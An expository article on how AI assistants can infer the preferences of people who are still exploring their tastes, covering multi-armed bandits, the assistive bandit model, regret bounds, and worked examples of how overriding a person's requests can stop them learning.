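# Assisting people who are still learning what they want

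## Choices made before a person knows their preferences

Preference inference means using people's behavior to work out what they want. News feeds and film recommendations depend on it, and roboticists hope to use it for household robots, since most people never write down what they want and often couldn't. The usual methods are based on the assumption that people already know what they like, so whatever a person picks most often is probably what that person likes best.

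A person's choices are weaker evidence of their preferences when the options are new to them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) gives the example of someone organising a desk who tries different layouts over time to see what works. If the screen stands on the left in the first week and in the middle in the second, a robot that helps with the tidying would be wrong to conclude after week one that the person likes the screen on the left. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang et al., 2018) uses the example of Romanian food. People who have never eaten it don't know how they feel about it until they visit a restaurant, and even then the meal may have been unusually good or bad. So an onlooker learns very little from the first visit, and the diner doesn't learn much either.

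Choices made before a person knows their preferences are exploratory. The person makes them to find out how good an option is, without believing it to be the best. Economists worry that their own theory assumes people choose according to a stable ranking that they already know. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2020) opens with a first encounter with celeriac and models people who learn their tastes only by consuming. Until they have learned their tastes, these people may choose badly by their own standards.

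### Random slips and a learner's mistakes

The standard model of preference inference allows for human error by treating the person as noisily optimal, meaning that they know the best option and pick it more often than any other, but make random mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, usually starts from this model. In the simplest version, the person makes a mistake with a small fixed probability, and each mistake is independent of everything that happened before.

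If that is how the person behaves, counting choices works very well. Suppose a person choosing between two desk layouts, A and B, picks the better one nine times in ten. An observer with no prior opinion sees them choose A on one day and then B on the next five. Each choice of B multiplies the odds that B is better by nine, and the single choice of A divides them by nine, so the odds in favour of B are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

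Now suppose the person is still learning what they like. They tried A on a day when their neck was stiff, tried B the next day and found it tolerable, and have stuck with B since. The record is the same, but it now justifies odds nowhere near 6,561 to 1. The choices on days three to six show only that B has not yet seemed worse than the person's one bad experience with A. Worse, the observer grows more confident with every further day of B, although the person learns nothing new about A.

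Unlike slips, a learner's mistakes depend on the person's past experiences and change over time. One unlucky day can produce a hundred wrong choices in a row, and a person who keeps learning will choose differently in month six than in week one. Chan and colleagues call this kind of error "stateful and self-reinforcing". Averaging over more data normally reduces noise, but here it can make inferences about the person's preferences worse.

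Options that a person never picks are just as hard to interpret. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage. Russell had deliberately not tasted it before publication and did not know whether he would like it. Someone could be convinced that they hate durian and avoid it for years, which would look like a firm preference, and then find it sublime when a piece turns up in a fruit salad.

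Russell separates two sources of uncertainty about one's own preferences. One is ignorance of a fact about oneself, such as whether one likes durian, which a person can learn by tasting it but not by thinking about it. The other is computational. A Go player may be unsure which of two positions to prefer because there are too many consequences to work through. Real decisions tend to involve both. A school leaver whose careers adviser suggests "librarian" or "coal miner" doesn't know how they feel about coal dust, can't work out how well each life could go, and also doesn't know whether the local mine will stay open.

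Russell also distinguishes updating a preference, which means getting evidence about what one liked all along, from changing it, which means coming to like something different, not necessarily because of evidence. The formal models mostly describe updating. Whether real tastes exist before people discover them is a separate dispute.

### The multi-armed bandit

The standard mathematical model of learning by trying is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which were once called "one-armed bandits". A player faces a row of these machines, and each arm pays a random reward whose average is fixed but unknown at the start. In every round the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. For a person discovering their tastes, an arm is a desk layout or a cuisine, and the reward is how much they enjoy it on that occasion.

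The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost in total by not having chosen the best arm every time. Write $\mu_k$ for the average reward of arm $k$, $\mu^*$ for the average of the best arm, $a_t$ for the arm pulled in round $t$, and $n_k(T)$ for the number of times the player has pulled arm $k$ by round $T$. Then

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)=\sum_{k}\left(\mu^*-\mu_k\right)n_k(T).$$

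The first sum runs over rounds and the second over arms, and they come to the same number.

Suppose three layouts have average comfort scores of 7, 5 and 4 out of ten. In the first ten days, a person uses the first layout four times and the others three times each. Their regret is 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15 points. If they then use only the first layout, the total stays at 15 and the average per day falls from 1.5 on day 10 to 0.15 on day 100. A second person has a stiff neck on their only day with the first layout and switches permanently to the second. Their regret then grows by 2 points a day, reaching 198 by day 100, and the average per day rises towards 2. The stiff neck itself adds no regret, because regret is calculated from the layouts' average scores and excludes luck.

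A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. In this example, only the first person's behaviour meets that standard. Chan and colleagues treat consistency as the simplest test of success, and it is lenient because it doesn't limit how long the learning takes. A stricter test looks at how fast total regret grows. A classic theorem shows that every strategy has some problem on which its expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and good strategies match that rate. Logarithmic growth is slow (going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm), but it never stops, because the learner can never be sure about the arms they have neglected and has to keep checking them.

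This is the conflict between exploration, trying something to learn about it, and exploitation, taking what looks best so far. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) illustrates it with someone who has moved to a new city and found a favourite restaurant. Going back means missing any better place they haven't discovered, and trying elsewhere means giving up a reliably good dinner. A strategy is consistent if it never stops trying every option but the share of rounds spent on these trials shrinks towards zero. Always taking the current favourite fails the first condition, and experimenting at a constant rate fails the second.

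The bandit model leaves out the kind of hard thinking a Go player does. In its simplest version, pulling one arm also reveals nothing about the others, whereas someone who dislikes one blue cheese has learned something about other blue cheeses. But the model keeps the feature that makes preferences hard to infer, which is that the person's choices depend on rewards only that person has felt.

### Rules a learner might follow

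To interpret a learner's choices, an assistant needs a model of how the learner makes them. Five decision rules recur in this literature, both as algorithms and as rough models of people.

- Epsilon-greedy: with probability 1 − ε the learner picks the arm with the best average so far, and otherwise picks an arm at random. At ε = 0 this is the purely greedy learner, who can get stuck like the person with the stiff neck.
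- Win-stay-lose-shift: where rewards are simply yes or no, the learner repeats a choice after a reward and switches at random after none. Only the last round counts.
- Thompson sampling: the learner holds a probability distribution over each arm's average, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm the learner knows little about sometimes draws high and so gets its turn.
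- Upper-confidence rules (UCB, for "upper confidence bound"): the learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the highest total.
- The Gittins index: each arm gets a score worked out from its own history, equal to the sure payment per round that would be just as attractive as carrying on with that arm and keeping the right to quit. Picking the highest score is optimal when the arms are independent and rewards lose value at a constant rate the further off they are.

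Win-stay-lose-shift is inconsistent because the learner never settles on the better arm. If one arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 40%, the learner leaves the good arm after one pull in five and the bad arm after three in five, so in the long run they spend a quarter of their pulls on the bad arm. They therefore lose an average of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 rewards per round, however long they continue.

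For UCB, Pandya and colleagues use the common version in which the learner picks the arm that maximises

$$\bar\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar\mu_i$ is the arm's average so far, $n$ the number of the current round and $n_i$ the number of times the learner has tried that arm. At round 20, an arm with 16 trials gets a bonus of about 0.61 and an arm with 4 trials gets about 1.22. The second arm wins even if its average is 0.6 lower. Anyone who reads that choice as liking has read it backwards: the learner thinks worse of the arm and picks it anyway, to find out more.

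Psychologists call it directed exploration when a learner favors the option they know less about. In random exploration, the learner's choices just become noisier. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) classifies UCB as directed exploration and Thompson sampling as random exploration. With two options, both rules depend on the difference in estimated value, but UCB also depends on the difference in their uncertainty, while Thompson sampling depends on their combined uncertainty. Researchers can therefore fit a person's choices to these quantities to see which rule describes them better.

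### How people explore when nobody helps

People are decent at short bandit problems. Pandya and colleagues recruited 52 people online to play six slot machines for 30 pulls, with payouts from 0 to 4 points. Playing without advice, they had an average regret of 23 points. In simulation, UCB also had a regret of 23, and a variant that explores less as the end approaches had 22. Epsilon-greedy did much worse, with 36 at ε = 0.1 and 40 at ε = 0.9. Matching UCB over 30 pulls is slightly less impressive than it seems, because UCB's guarantees concern long runs. One group of participants explored widely at first and then turned greedy, while the other explored at about the same rate throughout. Earlier studies that the paper reviews had found people exploring too much, too little, or both.

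*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assembled the largest body of data, from 1,392 participants in the Horizon Task. Each game has two slot machines. The player first makes four instructed pulls, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. They then choose freely, either once or six times. At the first free choice, players have the same kind of information in both versions, and only the number of choices left differs. With six left rather than one, players leaned more towards the machine they had seen less (directed exploration), and their choices were also noisier (random exploration). So people do more of both when there is time to use what they learn.

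The extra noise might have been a hidden rule that simple models miss. Luo and colleagues tested this by training seven kinds of neural network to predict the choices. Even with information about which participant was playing, the networks predicted 82% of first free choices correctly in the short games and 76% in the long ones. The gap appeared in the first game people played, and within the long games choices became more predictable as the end approached. A pattern could still exist, but all seven networks would be unlikely to miss a simple one.

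The standard model for inferring preferences uses a fixed error rate for each person, but here people's apparent error rate changed with the number of choices they had left. An assistant calibrated on someone's settled habits would therefore treat their early experiments as stronger evidence of their preferences than they are.

Counting choices can also mislead because the option a person visits most while exploring may simply be the one that confuses them most. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between "tables" to learn about. Differences in uncertainty predicted their choices better than expected information gain or how often they had met each table before, though people sometimes avoided uncertainty too. Simulated learners driven by uncertainty kept returning to the tables that were hardest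 to learn.

These findings all come from laboratory games, mostly played for points on a screen. Someone working out whether they like a cuisine gets vaguer feedback than a score, and may well search differently.

### The assistance game and what it takes for granted

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which the assistant does not know at the start. The assistant has to learn what the person wants while helping, mostly by watching what the person does. Russell (2022) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the person knows the reward function in the basic version of the game.

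Work at a much larger scale still makes that assumption. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible target structures where earlier work had fewer than 20. In tests with real players, it significantly cut the number of actions they needed. But the person in the model can see the target from the first move. Their behaviour is a function $\pi_H(a \mid s,\theta)$, the probability of action $a$ given the current state $s$ and the goal $\theta$. The function doesn't include past experience, and earlier theory shows that someone who knows the goal can play optimally without it. A person who is still learning what they want doesn't know $\theta$ and can rely only on what they have tried and how it felt.

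In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a person's uncertainty about her own preferences causes no particular problem for his approach. In his example, Robbie the robot learns Harriet's preferences by watching her, while she learns them by noticing her own reactions. Robbie might even know some of them before she does, for instance if he can detect that she has a strong genetic predisposition to despise durian. Russell seems right about the framework, since the mathematics allows for a Harriet who learns, but her learning makes her harder to model. To interpret a choice, Robbie now needs some idea of what she has tried, how it went and which rule she follows when unsure, and he observes only the first of these. Chan and colleagues built the assistive multi-armed bandit to study this situation. In it, a person feels the rewards, and an assistant who never sees them decides which arm to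 pull.

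## The assistive multi-armed bandit and when help is possible

The assistive multi-armed bandit divides the job of a bandit player between the person and the assistant. Chan and colleagues liken the arrangement to teleoperation, in which someone steers a robot from a distance. Each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an arm, $h_t$, based on the arms the assistant has executed so far and the rewards they paid.
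2. The assistant executes an arm, $a_t$, which may or may not be the one the person requested. It can use the whole record of requests, including the current one, and of its own past choices.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant executed and receives its reward, $r_t$. The assistant doesn't see the reward.

Regret depends only on the executed arms. If someone asks for a bad desk layout and the robot sets up a good one, the request adds no regret. But they learn nothing about the layout they asked for, because that day's comfort is evidence about the layout they used. An assistant that overrides requests therefore also chooses what the person learns, which affects what they ask for later.

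### Why the missing rewards matter

At the start, neither the person nor the assistant knows the arms' average rewards. The assistant can't see the rewards and learns about them only through the person's requests, which depend both on what the person has enjoyed and on how they explore. If the assistant could see the rewards, it could ignore the requests and run a good bandit algorithm such as UCB. If the person knew the averages, the assistant could take the requests at face value, apart from occasional mistakes.

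*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a small example to show how much the person's own knowledge matters. Someone drinks either coffee or tea every morning. One drink is worth 1 point to them and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. They lose 0.1 points if they make the drink themselves, but a robot can make it before they wake up without them losing any points.

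If the person already knows their favourite, the robot should wait one day, see what they make and then make that drink every morning. If the person doesn't know, this plan does badly because it assumes that they do. Their first drink is a guess, and the robot serves it forever, for an expected reward of 0.5 a day. With no robot, they would get 0.9 a day once they had found their favourite. The best plan is for the robot to make a drink on day one so that the person can taste it, let them make their own on day two, and copy that choice from day three. Over 30 days, the expected totals are 14.9 points for copying the first drink, 26.5 for no robot and 29.4 for the best plan.

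The problem is different when the person already knows what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the person sees their current preference in every round and the assistant sees the reward after acting. The two still have to work out, without talking, which of the person's actions should stand for which preference. This is difficult because the number of possible joint strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. The paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. These results don't carry over to a person who is still learning what they want, because that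 person has no known preference to signal.

### The least and the most an assistant can achieve

An assistant can always copy the person's request, executing $a_t=h_t$ in every round. The person then has the same experiences they would have had alone, so they make the same requests and have the same expected regret. The best possible assistant is therefore at least as good as none, however the person learns. If the person alone would achieve logarithmic regret, the pair can too.

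This guarantee is only that a harmless assistant exists, so a badly designed or badly trained one can still do damage. It also assumes that people request the same things with an assistant as they would choose alone, which may not be true of someone who expects the machine to correct them. An assistant that copies people's choices also copies all their mistakes, so someone who gave up on the best desk layout after one day with a stiff neck will never get it from that assistant.

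A person and an assistant together also can't do better than the best single player who sees the rewards. An ordinary bandit player sees the arms and their rewards, but the assistant sees the person's requests in place of the rewards. These requests depend only on past arms, past rewards and chance, so they can leave out information about the rewards but can't add any. A single player who sees every reward could therefore play both parts, first working out what the person would request and then what the assistant would do with the request. This player would pull the same arms as the pair and do equally well.

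The assistant can improve on the person's choices even though it knows less than they do, because most learners use their information badly. Someone who has felt every reward may still give up too early or keep switching at random. Chan and colleagues concede that the task looks "hopelessly difficult" when judged only by who knows more.

### Helping someone who already knows

The upper limit doesn't apply to a person who starts out knowing which arm is best, because their requests carry information that no bandit player begins with. Suppose such a person is noisily optimal. They make each request independently and ask for arm $i$ with a fixed probability $f_i$, which is highest for the best arm, $j^*$. Proposition 1 in Chan and colleagues covers an assistant that follows the most-frequent-choice rule, always executing the arm the person has requested most often so far. Its expected regret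 stays below a fixed limit however many rounds $T$ they play:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]\le\sum_{i\neq j^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}}-\sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

The assistant executes a worse arm $i$ in round $t$ only if that arm has had at least as many requests as the best one. Since the requests are independent, the probability of this is at most $e^{-ct}$ by the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, where $c$ is the squared difference in the denominator. This bound shrinks by a constant factor every round, so its sum over infinitely many rounds is finite, at most $1/c$. The assistant therefore executes arm $i$ in at most $1/c$ rounds in expectation, and each of those rounds lowers the expected reward by $\mu^*-\mu_i$.

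Suppose one arm gives 1 point 80% of the time, the other gives 1 point 40% of the time, and a person asks for the better arm nine times in ten. The numerator is 0.4, and the denominator is $(\sqrt{0.9}-\sqrt{0.1})^2$, which is also 0.4. The person and assistant can therefore expect to lose at most 1 point in total, however many rounds they play. An assistant that copied every request would lose an average of 0.04 points a round, or 400 points after 10,000 rounds.

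An ordinary bandit player can't match this. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, set out the classic lower bound for arms that pay 0 or 1. It applies to any strategy that does reasonably well on every such problem, meaning that its pulls of worse arms grow more slowly than any power of the number of rounds. In the long run, the regret of such a strategy after $n$ rounds is at least about

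$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{D_i}\,\ln n,\qquad D_i=\mu_i\ln(\mu_i/\mu^*)+(1-\mu_i)\ln\bigl((1-\mu_i)/(1-\mu^*)\bigr).$$

The quantity $D_i$ measures how easily a player can distinguish the rewards of a worse arm from those of an arm as good as the best. For average rewards of 0.4 and 0.8, it is about 0.38, so regret grows at least as fast as 1.05 times the logarithm of $n$. Every tenfold increase in the number of rounds requires about six more pulls of the worse arm, which add 2.4 points of regret. The player can't skip those pulls, because without them they couldn't rule out that the worse arm gives a reward 85% of the time.

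The difference arises because a bandit player has to pull an arm to learn about it, so checking a bad arm means accepting bad rewards. The assistant of a noisily optimal person gets new, independent evidence about which arm is best from the person's choice in every round, whichever arm it executes, so it can learn that an arm is worse without trying it.

The bound is finite but can be large. If the person in this example asked for the better arm 75% of the time, the bound would be 3 points. At 60% it would be about 20, and at 51% about 2,000. Without independent requests, the finite bound no longer follows, but Chan and colleagues show separately that the most-frequent-choice rule is still consistent whenever the best arm ends up as the most requested one.

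### Helping someone who is still learning

A learner can be relied on, at most, to request most often the arm that has seemed best so far, which may not be the best arm. Proposition 2 shows that some assistant can still make the pair consistent if, in every round, the person is more likely to request the arm with the highest average reward in their own experience than any other arm.

The method adapts one of the oldest ideas in the bandit literature. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) describes a player with two arms who sets aside certain rounds in advance for trying each. These rounds continue forever, but their share of all rounds approaches zero. In the remaining rounds, the player pulls the arm with the better average reward so far. Robbins showed that the player's average reward approaches that of the better arm. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence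 Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), no one knew how small total regret could be until Lai and Robbins found the logarithmic lower bound in 1985.

The assistant can keep to the timetable, but in the other rounds it executes the person's most frequent request, because it has no averages to tell it which arm is better. With two arms, it could execute A in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (the square numbers) and B in the round after each. Scheduled trials then take up 199 of the first 10,000 rounds, or about 2%, and about 0.2% of the first million.

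The proof that this works has four steps:

1. The assistant executes every arm infinitely often, so by the law of large numbers the person's average for each arm approaches its true average.
2. From some round on, the best arm therefore has the highest average in the person's experience and never loses that position.
3. From then on, the person is more likely to request the best arm than any other. Its count grows faster and eventually overtakes that of any arm that was ahead because of early mistakes.
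4. After that, the assistant executes the best arm in every unscheduled round. The scheduled rounds are a vanishing share of the total, so average regret falls to zero.

In the third step, the best arm's lead in probability must not shrink to zero, or chance could keep changing which arm has the highest count. For an epsilon-greedy person with a fixed ε below 1, the lead is constant.

The person with the stiff neck gets an average of 7 points of comfort from layout A and 5 from layout B, but on their first day with A they felt only 2. Without help, they would stay with B. Suppose every later day feels exactly average and the assistant uses the timetable of squares. The person asks for A on day 1 and for B on days 2 to 9. The scheduled trials on days 4 and 9 raise their average for A to (2 + 7 + 7)/3, or about 5.3, so from day 10 they ask for A. By then B leads by eight requests to one, so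 the assistant still sets up B on most days. On day 17 A receives its ninth request and passes B, and from day 18 the person gets A every day except for the rare trials of B.

Here the assistant has corrected too little exploration, because the timetable made the person try A again when they never would have otherwise. Hadfield-Menell describes the same fix for a greedy drinker who starts out expecting both coffee and tea to be awful. Whichever drink they try first turns out better than expected, so they never try the other, and half the time they settle on the worse one. A robot that serves both drinks solves the problem, even if making drinks takes the person no effort.

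The assistant also filters out noise. An epsilon-greedy person who picks at random in one round out of ten still requests the worse of two arms in 5% of rounds after learning which is better. With the arms that pay 80% and 40% of the time, they would lose 0.02 points a round on their own, or 200 points over 10,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million. The assistant ignores these stray requests because they never come close to a majority. Its scheduled trials of the worse arm lose about 40 points over 10,000 rounds and 400 over a million, on top of whatever the pair lost before the count settled.

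This assistant doesn't need to know how noisy the person is or how their noise changes over time, as long as the best-looking arm keeps a clear lead. Hadfield-Menell calls this a relatively robust solution because the same assistant can help a whole family of learners, but adds that the person and assistant may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best arm. One cause, as in the stiff-neck example, is that the assistant gives old requests as much weight as new ones. A person who has asked for the wrong layout for a year may therefore need about another year of better requests to change the assistant's choice.

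The timetable is also hard to set. If trials are frequent, the person learns quickly but sits at a bad desk more often than necessary. If trials are rare, a false first impression can last for years. Ordinary bandit players face a similar problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a version of epsilon-greedy in which the chance of a random pull falls in proportion to $1/t$. It achieves logarithmic regret only if the player sets the rate using a number smaller than the gap between the best arm and the next best, and it performs much worse if the player chooses that number badly. An assistant that never sees a reward has even less information for setting the rate. Proposition 2 gives no rate, and its timetable is the same for a hopeless arm and a nearly perfect one.

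### The assistant's problem as a hidden-state problem

To do better than a fixed timetable, the assistant has to adjust its trials to what the person probably knows. Chan and colleagues describe this task as a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of someone who acts in a world whose true state they can't see and who has to infer it from indirect signs. In the assistive bandit the parts are as follows:

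- The hidden state is the rewards' parameters, $\theta$, together with the person's internal state, $m$, which is whatever they remember of past arms and rewards.
- The assistant's action is the arm it executes.
- The assistant's observation is the person's request.
- The assistant's goal is the total of the person's rewards, which it never observes.

In the basic assistance game, only the person's goal is hidden. Here the person's memory is hidden too, and the assistant's own actions change it. Write $b_t(\theta,m)$ for the probability the assistant gives to each combination before round $t$, $\pi_H(h\mid m)$ for the probability that a person with memory $m$ requests arm $h$, and $U(m,a,r)$ for their memory after arm $a$ has paid $r$. After a round in which the person requested $h_t$ and the assistant executed $a_t$, the new probabilities are

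$$b_{t+1}(\theta,m')\propto\sum_{m}\sum_{r}b_t(\theta,m)\,\pi_H(h_t\mid m)\,P(r\mid\theta_{a_t})\,\mathbf{1}\{m'=U(m,a_t,r)\}.$$

The factor $\pi_H$ gives more weight to memories that would explain the request. The last two factors account for the reward the assistant didn't see. The assistant considers each reward the arm could have given, weights it by its probability, and works out what the person would now remember.

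The same request can therefore be weak evidence early on and strong evidence later. Suppose one of two cuisines pleases the person 80% of the time and the other 40%, and the assistant has no idea which is which. The person is greedy and breaks ties at random. Before they have tried either cuisine, a request for the first gives the assistant no information about their tastes. After one meal of each, the same request puts the odds at 7 to 3 that the first cuisine is better. After ten meals of each, the odds are about 33 to 1. So it may help for the assistant to serve a dish it expects the person to dislike, because trying it makes their later requests more informative.

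The calculation gets harder as the person remembers more. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift remembers only the last arm and whether it gave a reward. The assistant knows the arm, so only one yes-or-no fact is hidden. A person who keeps an average for each arm is much harder to track. With four arms pulled about equally often over 50 rounds, there are 33,124 possible combinations of successes, and the assistant has to consider each one alongside the arms' unknown true averages. If the person reasons in probabilities, the assistant needs a probability distribution over the probability distributions the person might hold.

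POMDP algorithms that plan by simulating many possible futures before every action were too slow for the large experiments Chan and colleagues wanted to run, so they trained a recurrent neural network instead. This kind of network carries information from one round to the next and can learn to keep track of the hidden state without calculating it explicitly. They trained it in simulation, using the simulated rewards to improve the network but never giving it those rewards as input.

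Both the exact calculation and the trained network depend on $\pi_H$, the rule the person uses to turn experience into requests, and nobody knows that rule exactly for real people. An assistant that assumes a learner already knows the best arm has the wrong $\pi_H$, so it has no reason to schedule trials. Proposition 4 shows that without scheduled trials, the most-frequent-choice rule can keep a greedy learner on the worse arm forever.

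## How overriding experiments can stop a person learning

Under the most-frequent-choice rule, an assistant gives a person whatever they have requested most often. Suppose someone has asked their assistant to order noodles for lunch 60 times over three months, and salad 4 times. If they ask for salad today, the assistant orders noodles. That is a better lunch than the one they requested if they know they prefer noodles and tapped the wrong button. But if they wanted to find out whether they like salad, the assistant has prevented them from trying it.

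Chan and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that this rule is consistent if the person requests the best arm most often, because the assistant stops losing reward once that arm permanently has the most requests. The best arm doesn't need a majority. With four arms, 26% of the requests could be enough if the other three shared the rest about equally.

The condition is about the requests a person makes while the assistant is choosing the arms. Someone who already knows what they want would make the same requests alone. A learner will ask for the best arm most often only if they discover that it is the best, and they may never discover this if the assistant waits for them to ask for it.

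### One known arm and one unknown arm

Chan and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that the most-frequent-choice rule is inconsistent on at least one bandit problem when the person is a greedy learner, who always requests the arm that looks best so far. Their proof uses what they call a 1½-arm bandit, in which the person already knows the average reward of one arm and has to learn about the other.

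Suppose the known arm is the person's usual café, where they enjoy half of their lunches, and the unknown arm is a new café, where they would enjoy 70%. An enjoyed lunch is worth 1 point, so the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. The person starts with a uniform prior, considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for the new café. After $n$ lunches there, $s$ of them enjoyed, their estimate of the rate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. This starts at 1/2, the same as the usual café's rate, and they decide to try the new café first.

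With probability 0.3 the person doesn't enjoy the lunch, and their estimate drops to 1/3. On day 2 they ask for the usual café. Each café now has one request, so if the assistant breaks ties in favor of the current request, it orders from the usual one. The person never asks for the new café again, and the assistant never orders from it again.

The proof has two steps:

1. If the person requests the known arm and the assistant executes it in the same round, both will do so in every later round. A lunch at the usual café adds nothing to what the person knows about either café, so their estimates stay the same and so does their request. That request gives the usual café one more vote, so the assistant doesn't change its choice either.
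2. This happens with positive probability, here at least 0.3. From then on the person loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points a day. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points a day in the long run, and it never shrinks towards zero as consistency requires.

The result doesn't depend on how the assistant breaks ties. If ties went to the café that was previously ahead, the person would get a second lunch from the new café on day 2. A second bad lunch would lower their estimate to 1/4, and on day 3 the usual café would lead by two requests to one. The probability of getting stuck this way is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is smaller but still positive.

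Staying with the known arm forever can be the right choice. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) showed that, for a wide class of ways to weigh future rewards against present ones, even a player who plans ahead perfectly in this kind of problem should always follow one pull of the known arm with another. The greedy person's mistake is to give up on the unknown arm too early. After one bad lunch, they can expect to lose 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a point by trying the new café a second time. If they enjoy it (probability 1/3), their estimate returns to 1/2 and a third try has no expected loss. If they enjoy that one as well (probability 1/2), their estimate rises to 3/5, and they expect to gain 0.1 points a day by staying with the café. With 13 days left, 11 would come after these two tries, for an expected gain of 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.1 × 11, or about 0.18 points, which is already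 slightly more than the expected loss of about 0.17.

This greedy person would also get stuck without the assistant. If they prefer the new café whenever the two look equally good, they abandon it permanently once their bad lunches there outnumber the good ones. The probability that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, compared with only about 33% with the assistant. If the person has asked for the new café many times, the assistant keeps choosing it for a while after they come to think it is worse, and sometimes those extra lunches change their mind. So the example shows an assistant failing to correct a mistake that the person would have made anyway, which the scheduled trials of Proposition 2 would correct.

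### How often greedy learners get stuck

The classic argument that greedy learners fail relies on an unlucky start, in which all of the learner's first samples of the best arm are poor. This would almost never happen to a learner who began with twenty samples of each arm. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a much stronger result. It models a series of customers who see all earlier reviews and choose between two products. If each customer picks the product with the better average so far, the series behaves like one greedy learner. The customers can then settle on the worse product even when they begin with many reviews of both, and this is likely enough that expected total regret grows in proportion to the number of customers.

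A small share of optimists, who give products the benefit of the doubt when reviews are few, sharply reduces these losses. A person can protect themselves in the same way by occasionally choosing an option that doesn't look best. But an assistant that acts on what most of the person's requests favor filters out these choices.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner who knows something about how the arms are related can get stuck on a worse arm. For problems with a finite number of possible reward patterns, this can happen only if there is a "decoy", a false picture of the arms that makes a worse arm look best but is right about that arm's average reward. The person at the usual café has such a picture. They think it is the better café and expect to enjoy half of their lunches there. Because they do enjoy half, they won't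 discover the error however many more lunches they eat there. If they knew that the two cafés' rates of enjoyable lunches add up to 1.2, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 0.5 at one would imply 0.7 at the other.

People do know things like this about food, and it should help them. But Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those in which similar arms give similar rewards. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes that some risk of permanent failure is typical. The risk can be very small, though, since the proofs often show only that it is above zero.

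### Why more requests don't correct a learner's errors

A greedy learner's requests can all result from a single event. Suppose the assistant knows that the person is greedy and that they enjoy either 70% or 30% of lunches from the new café, with both equally likely at first. If the person asks for the usual café on day 2, the assistant can infer that the first lunch was bad. A bad lunch has probability 0.7 if the new café is the worse one and 0.3 if it is the better one, so the odds are 7 to 3 that it is worse. After that bad lunch, the person would keep asking for the usual café in either case, so their later requests add no evidence and the odds are still 7 to 3 on day 1,000.

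An assistant that assumes the person's errors are independent would instead count that one bad lunch hundreds of times. The errors are stateful because each request depends on what the person remembers. They are also self-reinforcing because each lunch at the usual café replaces one that could have changed that memory.

The errors that last are also mostly false bad impressions, because people avoid what they think is bad and so don't get the experience that could correct their opinion. Psychologists call this the "hot stove effect." *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of a newcomer who happens to hear a boring talk at a good lecture series and never returns. Someone who hears the one brilliant talk in a dull series goes back and soon finds out that the series is dull. Real people may be less vulnerable than the greedy learner, since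 Rich and Gureckis note that researchers have had trouble producing the simple version of the effect in the laboratory. In their own experiment, however, people who got no feedback on the options they avoided learned less accurately.

### When the assistant causes the harm

A person who explores a little would escape the trap alone, so they have more to lose from an assistant that overrides them. Suppose someone has never tried the new café. They usually ask for the café that looks better, but on 5% of days they ask for the other one to see what it is like. Without the assistant, the probability that they try the new café at least once in 50 days is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. In time they learn that it is better, and then they lose only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points a day from occasional visits to the old one.

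Suppose the person now has an assistant that follows the most-frequent-choice rule and has ten requests for the usual café on record. It treats requests for the new café as mistakes and orders from the usual one every time. If one request in twenty is for the new café, the probability that requests for it ever equal those for the usual one is less than one in a trillion. The person never eats at the new café and loses 0.2 points a day, twenty times as much as they would in the long run without help.

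The robot that keeps serving coffee or tea according to a person's first guess about which they prefer does the same kind of harm. Hadfield-Menell calls the result "persistent misalignment" and attributes it to the robot overestimating how much the person can tell it about their own rewards. He sees a trade-off for designers between giving a system enough information about the goal to make it useful and avoiding unrealistic assumptions about what the person knows.

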